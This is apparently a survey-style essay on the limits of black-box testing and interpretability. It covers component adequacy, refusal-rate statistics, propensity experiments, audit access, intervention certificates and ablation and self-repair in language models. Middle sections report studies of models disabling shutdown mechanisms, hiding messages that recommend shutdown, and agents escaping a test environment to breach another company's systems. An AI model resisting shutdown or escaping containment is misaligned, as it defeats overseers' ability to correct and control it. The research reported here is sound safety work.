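Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, accepts both axioms but finds them of limited use for building software from ready-made components. The axioms establish only that bad cases exist, not how common they are. They also treat a program as a sequence of code blocks and assume that testers meet a criterion in full, which rarely happens.

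Rosenblum therefore defines adequacy relative to the program that uses the component. Only some of the inputs a component could accept are relevant, meaning that the program can pass them to it. A criterion divides the inputs into groups, and tests of the component are adequate for the program if they include a relevant input from every group that has one. Tests of the whole program are adequate on the component if they make the program pass it an input from each of those groups.

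By this standard, a few sorted lists could be adequate tests of `largest` for use in `top_score`, but not for use in a program that passes it unsorted lists. Conversely, Rosenblum proves that tests can satisfy a criterion for the component on its own and still miss the inputs that a particular program uses. A supplier may therefore have to keep adding tests as more programs use its component.

### Independent variation over the right range

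In both fields, data on a whole system determine a part's behavior only if the part's inputs vary independently over the range in question. The controller in the feedback example ties the input to the disturbance, so the input doesn't vary independently, and `largest` in the code example never receives an unsorted list, so its inputs don't cover the range. The part's response must also affect something the tester records, so the network theorems specify measurements as well as injections.

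If a component is linear, engineers can predict its output for inputs outside the range they tested. A gain of 3 measured with inputs between −1 and 1 also holds for an input of 100, so the output will be 300. A real amplifier might follow the same rule up to an output of 30 and then go no higher. Tests with small inputs would miss this limit, and the prediction of 300 would be ten times too high. Software testers can't assume linearity, so they have to sample inputs from the range they want to know about.

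### Which assumptions fail for language models

Language models are closer to the software case. A model may refuse two requests in one message that it would answer separately, so its response to the combination is not the sum of its responses to the parts. The classifiers in Claude Fable 5 add another discontinuity, because a small change in wording can determine which of two models answers. A tester therefore can't estimate something like a gain on easy requests and apply it to difficult ones.

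The developer of an assistant knows which text each filter receives, but a customer may not know that there is a filter. Anyone with the model's weights knows its complete internal wiring, but this saves little work. In most language models, each component adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input, so a component in an early layer feeds almost everything after it. The input-based method of Gevers and colleagues requires estimating d × (d + 1) responses for a component that feeds d others. The module in their simulation requires 12, but a component that feeds 1,000 others would require 1,001,000.

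The parts may also change. Rosenblum warned that a supplier could replace a component in a running system without the tester's knowledge, and that earlier tests might then be inadequate. Companies that use a model over the internet face the same risk. More subtly, when an assistant stores notes, a strange input in one session can change how it behaves in the next. Testers can avoid this by restoring the same notes before each run.

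In other respects, a language model is easier to study than a machine in a factory. Fixing its random choices removes most of what v stands for in the feedback example, and a developer can give a component inputs directly. For example, a developer who wants to know whether an old filter would work with a newer model can collect 2,000 of the newer model's drafts, including some that break the rules, pass them straight to the filter and count the violations it misses. The result applies to drafts like those in the sample, so the developer should repeat the test if users start sending different kinds of requests.

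## What black-box tests can establish about the inside of an AI system

A customer or an outside auditor can choose the requests an AI system receives, and sometimes the files, tools and messages the model encounters while it works, and record what the system does. They usually can't send drafts directly to a filter or set a value inside a model. They can therefore measure how the assembled system behaves and find out which features of its inputs cause a given answer, but they can rarely determine what one component contributes.

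### Estimating how often something happens

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 requests at random from those that users send, and the system refuses 300 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, the true refusal rate for such requests lies between 25.7% and 34.3%, with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes nothing about how the system works, so the result would be the same for a single model, a model with three filters or a team of people. It applies only to the system as assembled and to requests drawn in the same way.

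Rare failures take far more tests to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests, a tester has to send about 30,000. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that systems capable of severe harm typically have to meet a standard of around one failure in a billion, and that no known method can show through black-box testing alone that a conventional safety-critical system meets it. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that rare, a tester would have to send about three billion requests.

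A failure can also be rare in testing and common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test almost entirely on clear roads and then sell in a snowy region. Suppose some feature of a request always triggers a violation, and it appears in one test request in 10,000 but in 20% of requests after release. Srivastava proves that after 1,000 random test requests, every method of estimating the violation rate after release has an expected error of at least 4.5 percentage points in the worst case. After 30,000 requests, that minimum falls to about 0.25 points.

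Srivastava also calculates that an evaluator who could detect the trigger inside the model would need only a manageable number of samples. The comparison overstates the benefit of internal access, because some of this evaluator's advantage comes from being able to draw requests from real use, which the black-box tester never sees.

### Experiments on a system's inputs

A tester who changes one feature of the input and holds the rest fixed can find what causes a behavior as well as how often it occurs. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) showed how to do this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, where they treated small game-playing agents as black boxes and intervened on their surroundings.

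In one game, an agent walks through a T-shaped maze to a reward at the left or right end. The floor is grass or sand, and in the standard mazes the floor type always indicates which side the reward is on. Two agents each went to the correct side in about 99% of runs in these mazes. Experimenters then chose the reward's position independently of the floor. When the reward was on the left, one agent still found it 99.6% of the time, but the other found it only 53.6% of the time. The second agent had trained only on mazes where floor and reward matched, and had learned to follow the floor.

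A second game led to a conclusion about a component. An agent sees a cue at the start of a wide corridor and has to turn the correct way at the far end. It could store the cue in an internal memory or walk along the left or right wall and use its position as a reminder. Déletang and colleagues pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along. An agent with a memory layer still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time. An agent without one did so in 10.7% of runs after one cue and 0.4% after the other. An agent that recovered must have carried the cue internally, because the push had made its position misleading. The inference works because the experimenters could list the places where the information might be and rule out all but one. The test does not show which part of the network held the cue, or what would happen if someone removed that part.

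The researchers also asked what an agent would have done in a situation that never occurred. They watched an unknown agent collect a red reward behind one door and calculated a 99.2% chance that it would have collected a red reward if the other door had been open. That figure depends on assuming that the agent was one of two known types, one preferring red and the other green. Déletang and colleagues accept that nobody could make a meaningful claim like this without a suitable population of similar agents.

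Researchers now run such experiments on language models at a much larger scale. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied unsanctioned behaviour, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the AI down. They built 11 simulated workplaces and independently varied 12 features, including whether the AI had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and the date. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. They used odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%.

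Researchers compared how often models interfered with their own shutdown under different conditions, because a single rate has too many possible explanations. If one model interferes less often than another, it may care less about surviving, or it may just be less willing to interfere with any process people have set up. Under these two explanations, the model would behave differently when the threat doesn't look like a shutdown. Varying whether the model is under threat, or whether interfering would work, helps to distinguish them.

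When stating a goal or adding a goal conflict had a large effect, it was the expected effect in 92% of cases, so these are probably real causes of the behaviour. The reason for the effect is harder to establish. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Three Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict, but often didn't when there was one. Transcripts showed that they often asked the user for clarification instead. Järviniemi and colleagues think the models may simply have judged that a tense situation called for checking first. They accept that their method is "behaviourist in nature" and does not produce an explicit model of how the AI decides.

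The same difficulty arises in tests of shutdown resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some of the models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a small study of Gemini 2.5 Pro in an environment where others had reported such resistance. When the researchers added a statement that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. This favours the explanation that the model had misunderstood its priorities, although a model with a weak drive to preserve itself might also obey a clear order.

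*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) runs one fixed response through a model under two prompts and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each next word. It then trains a small module to edit the model's internal values so that one set of probabilities resembles the other. The edits suggest where the change in prompt had its effect, and the paper tests this by swapping activations. The method can reveal effects that the model's own text never mentions, but it requires access to the weights.

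### What an auditor can't separate

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) apply the point about components to outside audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Engineers normally trace a fault by studying a system's parts separately, but an auditor who can only send requests may not know what the parts are, and can't study an input or output filter apart from the rest of the system. Such an auditor couldn't tell system X, whose filter blocks forbidden drafts, from system Y, whose model refuses by itself.

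Casper and colleagues also argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The estimate of the refusal rate relies on one such assumption, random sampling, but random samples can miss rare inputs that an attacker would deliberately look for. Tests can show that a failure exists by finding an example, but finding no examples is much weaker evidence that the system has no failures.

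One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor worried that a model panders to users' politics could try many conversations and find no difference in its answers. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier that reads the model's internal activations couldn't tell whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, since the model could hardly adapt to something it hadn't represented. Even then, a better classifier might find the information.

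Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access, including trade secrets and the risk that someone will copy the model. Casper and colleagues report that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated and propose compromises, such as letting auditors run internal tests on the developer's servers or at its offices.

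Access to the main model doesn't automatically include the filter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) therefore lists classifiers alongside activations and gradients in its highest level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Even investigators of a serious incident may get little more. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external inquiry into how OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, were limited to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

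How much deeper access helps depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and how much of the audited model it could see:

- **Fairness:** To estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than internal access.
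- **Manipulation:** To detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input, internal access was decisive.
- **Lies:** To detect lies by four language models, only access to the first hidden layer was crucial. For kinds of lie missing from the training data, more access did not always help.

These results fit the difference between behaviour and mechanism. The fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so more outputs give a better estimate. Whether a reported response really came from the given input depends on how someone produced it. However, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is still unclear whether current methods for studying networks' internal mechanisms can handle the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

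### How far a claim is from being false

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish, and how much testing that takes. In the paper, a system's mechanism is the rule that takes it from one state to the next. A claim is a statement that some number calculated from the mechanism is above a threshold, for example that a network's circuit has more than two parts. A certificate is a procedure that runs trials until it either asserts the claim or gives up. At an error level α of 0.05, it has at most a 5% chance of ever asserting a false claim, whatever the true mechanism is.

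To establish a claim, an experimenter has to rule out every mechanism that would make it false. The hardest to rule out is the one whose results look most like those of the true mechanism. The information distance D* measures how quickly the best available experiment separates the two:

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ]

θ is the true mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism under which the claim would be false. Each a is an action available to the experimenter, such as sending a particular input or setting a particular unit, and wₐ is the share of trials spent on it. Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of the possible results of a when the mechanism is θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how much one trial raises the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of θ over θ′, on average. The experimenter chooses the shares wₐ that best distinguish θ from whichever θ′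 is hardest to tell apart from it.

He and colleagues prove that a certificate that is sure to assert a true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01, that is about 300 trials, because each trial multiplies the odds against the nearest rival by only about 1.01 and the odds must reach 20 to 1. With 100 trials, no certificate has more than a 57% chance of success. If D* is zero, a certificate asserts a true claim at most 5% of the time, the same limit as for false claims, however long the experiment runs.

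The example of a model behind a filter shows how access changes D*. Suppose 10% of the model's drafts break a rule, and a tester wants to establish that the share is below 20%. The nearest rival is a model that breaks the rule in exactly 20% of drafts.

| What the tester records and knows | D* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| The drafts themselves | 0.037 | 82 |
| Only whether the final answer breaks the rule, with a filter known to miss 1% of violations | 0.0003 | 9,700 |
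| The same, with a filter whose miss rate is unknown | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last case, a model with 20% bad drafts and a filter that misses 0.5% of them would produce the same rate of bad answers, one in 1,000. A tester who knows enough about the filter can do without access to the drafts, but needs more than a hundred times as many trials. The closer the claim is to being false, the more trials it takes to establish. To show that the share was below 12%, the tester would need at least 1,500 trials even when reading the drafts directly.

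### Two networks with the same behaviour

The clearest case of zero distance in *The price of knowing how a network computes* is a pair of tiny networks. One has four noisy parity units that feed back into one another, and each usually switches on when an odd number of its inputs are on. The other is a chain without feedback, in which each unit copies the one before it with some errors. For any input, both networks have exactly the same output probabilities two steps later.

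The networks differ in integrated information, a quantity that one theory of consciousness identifies with consciousness. It depends on how a system's parts affect one another, and is 0.28 bits for the looped network and zero for the chain. D* for the claim that the looped network has some integrated information is zero in any experiment that only sets the input and reads the output after two steps, so a million such trials would be no more informative than one. But when He and colleagues also recorded a single interior unit, about 17 trials were enough on average to give odds of 20 to 1, even with a sensor that was wrong 10% of the time. When they recorded all four units, about four trials were enough.

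He and colleagues prove that, for any delay the experimenter picks, every such looped network has a twin without loops that matches its input-output behaviour at that delay. The match holds only at that delay, so a tester who knew which delay the twin was built for could tell the networks apart by reading the output at another time. A fixed behavioural test, however, always leaves open whether the network has loops.

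Partial internal access may not be enough to determine a system's integrated information. In one version of the four-unit network, with a single unit unrecorded, networks with anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits of integrated information produced identical one-step recordings. The largest possible value for a four-unit system is 1.21 bits, so the recordings barely narrowed the range. In a five-unit network with two units unrecorded, longer recordings could not distinguish the candidate networks, but setting one of the unrecorded units once distinguished them.

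Even with full access to a system, the margin by which a claim about its integrated information holds doesn't show how much evidence the claim needs. Calculating integrated information means finding the division of the system that does the least damage per broken connection, then reporting the damage from that division. A tiny change in the network can alter which division is selected and make the reported number jump. In one family of networks, integrated information exceeded 0.5 bits by about 0.39 bits right up to such a jump. Yet D* was 0.594h², where h is the distance to the jump, so the minimum number of trials rises from about 3,200 to 13 million as h shrinks from 0.04 to 0.000625.

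### Equal accuracy with different circuits

Researchers select and report in the same way when they look for a circuit, a small set of components that carries out a task. In a common test, a language model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone a drink, and it has to supply the missing name. The right answer is Mary, or John if the sentence says that Mary gave the drink. He et al. copied the outputs of chosen attention heads from one version into the other at the last word and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of heads that changed the answer in more than 90% of cases.

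Accuracy did not determine circuit size. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, needed three attention heads, while five models with the same architecture needed two, and all six were about 99% accurate. Ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, differed only in random starting point and data order, and all ended with an accuracy between 91% and 99%. The circuit had one head in two of the runs, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining run, no pair of heads was enough, and the smallest working set the search found had five.

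Circuits also changed while accuracy changed little. In the training run that the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not have known that removing that head now had a different effect.

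The usual way to check a circuit is to try it on a batch of prompts and see whether its success rate passes the threshold. This often goes wrong when the true rate is close to the threshold. In the GPT-2 models, the check accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. In the Pythia models, the error rate with 100 prompts was also 38%, for claims that were false by up to two points. The check accepts a claim if any candidate set passes, and with hundreds of candidates, one may pass by luck. The certificates account for this, and no claim that was false by half a point was certified in 3,600 audits of the GPT-2 models.

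He and colleagues then tested the theory on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before running the live tests, they registered each claim and a prediction of how many interventions it would need. Of 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough, they certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of these. Claims that no smaller circuit would work took more interventions, because they require evidence against every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000.

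They audited refusals in the same way. The five models they tested refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests. Using 120 to 200 live queries, they certified that a model would refuse fewer than 10% of these requests if one direction were removed from its internal values. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless ones. Nobody could have predicted either result from the refusal rates alone.

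Each certificate covers only one kind of intervention on one population of prompts, and several different sets of heads may pass the same test. The 220 certificates took 340,000 live queries, but finding the candidates took about eight million interventions. All the models have public weights and are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

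Some testers don't need to know the mechanism, as long as they can predict what the system will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far behaviour alone supports such predictions. They make assumptions that favour the observer:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. Utility is a score between 0 and 1.
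- The agent is "grounded", which means that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where people have observed it.
- The observer has unlimited data from that environment, covering every possible decision, the circumstances and the resulting utility.

The main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. A variable Z records which of two blood-pressure levels a patient has. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer can't tell apart. The table shows who gets a good result in the data, and what two possible world models predict if every patient takes a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Each cell gives the result under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

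| Patient type | Z in the data | Result in the data | Z fixed at 1, world model P | Z fixed at 1, world model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad / good | bad / good | bad / good |
| 2 | 0 | bad / good | bad / bad | good / bad |
| 3 | 0 | good / bad | bad / good | good / bad |
| 4 | 1 | good / good | good / good | good / good |
| 5 | 0 | bad / bad | bad / good | good / bad |

Both world models fit the data perfectly. They differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, for whom nobody has observed Z at 1. Under P, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients taking the second drug and treatment 0 works for 20%, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Under Q, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so it would choose treatment 0. People can't tell which treatment the AI will choose for patients who take the second drug by watching it treat patients who don't, however long they watch.

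Behaviour still narrows the possibilities. For this kind of change, Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the data rule out a decision. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is the probability that Z is 1 and treatment 1 works, plus the probability that Z is 1 and treatment 0 fails, minus 1. Here that is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives −0.8, so the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and either treatment could be better. Prediction works when the new condition was already common in the old environment. If Z had been 1 for 90% of patients, and among them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, the smallest possible advantage would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the observer could be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1.

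Other theorems cover different kinds of change. If the AI is also grounded in environments where someone has already set some of the relevant variables, the range narrows. If the AI learns that a mechanism has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data. Knowing the new population's makeup can help, but may not be enough. In the example, the developers move the AI to older patients, of whom 90% rather than 40% have Z at 1. The guaranteed minimum for treatment 1's advantage is then −0.55, which still doesn't settle the choice.

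A language model may not maximise anything so consistently, and its beliefs may be wrong. Bellot and colleagues show that weakening the assumptions usually widens the range. If the AI's beliefs about probabilities can be off by up to 0.1, the minimum for treatment 1 in the original example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI pursues its own idea of a good result, which agrees with the real one in at least 90% of good cases, the minimum is −0.64. If nothing links the two ideas, the minimum is −1, and the AI's behaviour rules out nothing. Knowing which variables affect which can narrow the range again. The ranges also allow for every logically possible world model. Someone who has studied many similar systems might reasonably consider some of these models far-fetched, but would be relying on more than this AI's behaviour.

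Behaviour also limits what a grounded AI can believe about harm, which here means making someone worse off than a default decision would have. Suppose the default works for 80% of patients and the AI's choice works for 70%. The AI's choice must then harm at least 10% of patients, and it can harm at most 30%, since it fails for only 30%.

An AI's behaviour puts no useful limit on how counterfactually fair it considers its decisions. A decision is fair in this sense if the AI would expect the same result for the same person had they belonged to another group, such as another sex or race. If people in the original group get a good result 70% of the time, the change the AI expects from switching their group could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so no record of behaviour can show that the AI considers its decisions unfair or nearly fair. An auditor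 can still measure whether average decisions differ between groups, as in the fairness audits by Goyal and colleagues, because that difference is a property of the outputs. More queries will improve the estimate.

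## Removing parts of a network: ablation and compensation

To ablate a component, researchers overwrite its output and let the later layers run as usual. This requires the model's weights, which a black-box tester doesn't have. Researchers measure the effect as a change in the model's accuracy, in the score it gives the right next word, or in the gap between that score and the score of a wrong word.

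### The replacement value

An experimenter can't just leave a gap, because the later layers need some number to calculate with. Imagine a neuron in a model that judges whether statements are true. Its activation is 10 on a true statement and 8 on a matching false one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) works with six ways of choosing a replacement, including these four:

| Method | Replacement in the example | Question it answers |
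|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What if the neuron added nothing? |
| Mean ablation | 9, the average over true and false statements | What if the neuron's output were typical but never varied? |
| Resample ablation | 10 or 8, taken from a random statement | What if the neuron responded to some other statement? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the network do if the neuron's output never varied? |

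Zero ablation sets the neuron's output to zero, which has the same effect as permanently removing the neuron. The later layers have only ever received values of around 9 from this neuron, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. Zero ablation here removes both the difference of 2 that separates true statements from false ones and a constant contribution on which later layers may depend.

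According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across a set of reference prompts and preserve whatever is constant. The result therefore depends on the reference prompts. For example, replacing a neuron's activation with its average over true and false English sentences keeps anything the neuron contributes to English grammar, while using an average over text in many languages might not.

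The result of resample ablation also depends on which random statement is drawn. If the statement happens to be true, a neuron that was at 10 stays at 10 and the experimenter has removed nothing. Researchers therefore average over many draws.

### States the network never reaches in use

Ablation can produce combinations of internal values that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that models never encounter such combinations in training, so their responses may be erratic and easy to misread.

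This can happen even when every individual value is normal, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that two numbers inside a network, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives the point (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If an experimenter runs the first input but takes the second number from the other, the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin. Such swaps eventually produce a point outside almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

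Such a state may be harmless, because the direction in which it is unusual may not affect later layers. It is misleading when it activates a pathway that never operates in normal use, because the output may then change, or stay the same, for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues found unnatural states with three common intervention methods, though they stress that this alone doesn't make the results wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests which interventions mislead by adding pathways to real models. These pathways have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so any effect they have during an intervention must be an artefact.

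A related worry is that the damage from an ablation may reflect only the size of the disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, using image classifiers and 50,000 pictures. For each block of the network, they compared mean ablation with a scrambled version that changed the same values by the same total amount but shuffled the changes among them. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two did almost equal damage, with an average difference in accuracy that was probably between −0.04 and +0.02 percentage points. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than scrambled ones, so the method can detect a block whose specific output matters. Removing a single block from MambaVision lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points on average, and any disturbance of the same size in the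 same place would have caused most of that loss.

### Self-repair

Components add their outputs to a running total, so researchers can calculate how much one component adds to the right word's score if everything after it stays the same. They call this the component's direct effect. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes how later components respond, and the two effects often differ.

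Rushing and Nanda give the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating it should lower the right word's score by 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2. Changes elsewhere must have made up the other 0.3:

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

The calculation assumes that the replacement output adds roughly nothing to the correct word's score, which is usually true if that output comes from unrelated text. Judging the head by ablation alone would give an estimate of less than half of what it adds in the intact network.

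Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small while studying how it completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Three "name mover" heads are largely responsible for copying the name to the output. When researchers ablated them, the model still usually found the name because other heads, now called backup name movers, contributed more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three heads reduced the gap between the right and wrong names' scores only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

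In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer (a layer of neurons) in turn, replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts, and calculated the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation.

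"The Hydra Effect" gives examples in which removing one attention layer led a later one to contribute more. The name comes from the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The paper also reports that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's leading answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that supports the answer is missing. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers.

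McGrath and colleagues use two toy networks to separate the two effects. In both, the first component passes on 5. In one network, a later component always subtracts whatever the first supplies, so the output is 0. In the other, the later component adds 5 only if the first component doesn't supply it, so the output is 5. Ablating the first component doesn't change either network's output, so the experiment can't show whether the later component cancels the first one's contribution or replaces it when it is missing.

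### Proposed causes

The paper that first reported backup heads suggested that they result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages spare capacity. But the model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training sometimes breaks components by accident, with a similar effect, but they did not test this.

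*Copy Suppression* (2023) identified part of the mechanism in GPT-2 small. Two "negative" heads normally push down the score of a name that the model is already about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to push down. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads worked differently.

Rushing and Nanda then tested ordinary text instead of special tasks. They ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens from a training dataset. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was partial and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

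They traced some of the repair to a routine rescaling step. Before it scores the possible next words, a model divides its running total by a number S that reflects the total's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so S falls to a smaller number S′, and the division boosts everything that is left. If no other component responds, the right word's score changes by:

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

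If the original score is 15 and the ratio is 1.02, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, rather than by −0.5. The rescaling offsets nearly 0.3 without any component taking over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. The ratio also depends on the replacement value. Among the words where one head in the small model Pythia-160M contributed most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% with resample ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

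Another cause has been called anti-erasure. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, the pair adds 0.3x. Ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the 0.7x difference looks like repair. A few neurons had large effects of this kind. In Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases studied, though which neuron did so varied between prompts.

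Rushing and Nanda also discuss the idea that each layer treats the running total as a draft answer and tries to reduce the remaining error. If a head were ablated, a later head that can do the same job would then reduce the error left behind. They found some evidence for this idea in heads that contribute less when an experimenter adds each head's output back into its own input. But heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous word, don't seem to have replacements. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

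### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the later components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already counteracting it in the intact network, and that ablation only reduces this counteraction.

The researchers studied one model from each of four families, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed in one detail. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

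In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for more than half of the margin in favour of the right verdict. When they gave Gemma's core the activations it has on the partner statement, the margin, summed over both statements, fell from 9.50 to 4.38, or by 53.9%. The core's share ranged from 52.7% in Llama to 56.6% in Mistral.

The researchers then varied how strongly they disturbed the core. If an experimenter sets a core neuron to the value v, the strength, or dose, is:

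λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. If the neuron's activation is 10 on the true statement and 8 on the false one, then during a run on the true statement m is 9 and Δ is −2. Leaving the neuron at 10 gives λ = 1, the intact network. Setting it to 9 gives λ = 0, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, and setting it to 8 gives λ = −1, a complete swap.

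At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. They replaced that component's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, with the core disturbed to the same degree, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. The contribution E is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. It roughly followed a straight line:

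E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A component is a relay if its γ is positive, meaning it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if its γ is negative, meaning it works against that signal.

A neuron in Qwen's last layer shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. On true statements, its own term was about −1.78 and its γ about −1.16. The line gives these contributions:

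| Dose | State of the core | Neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | Intact | −2.94 |
| λ = 0 | Signal removed | −1.78 |
| λ = −1 | Swapped | −0.62 |

The neuron's contribution counts against the right verdict in all three rows, but less strongly as the core's signal weakens. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would see the contribution rise by 1.16 after the ablation and might mistake this for compensation. The contributions of other counterweights do change sign, such as one in Gemma that went from −1.42 with the core intact to +0.47 after a full swap.

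### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues chose their later components from the weights alone, looking for ones that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth or falsity. The core's signal could reach 81 of them. For 68 of these, γ was reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The test shows that the 68 components respond to the core, but not that their response is linear. The ratio of 52 to 16 can't be generalized to all neurons, because the researchers selected components for their effect on these words.

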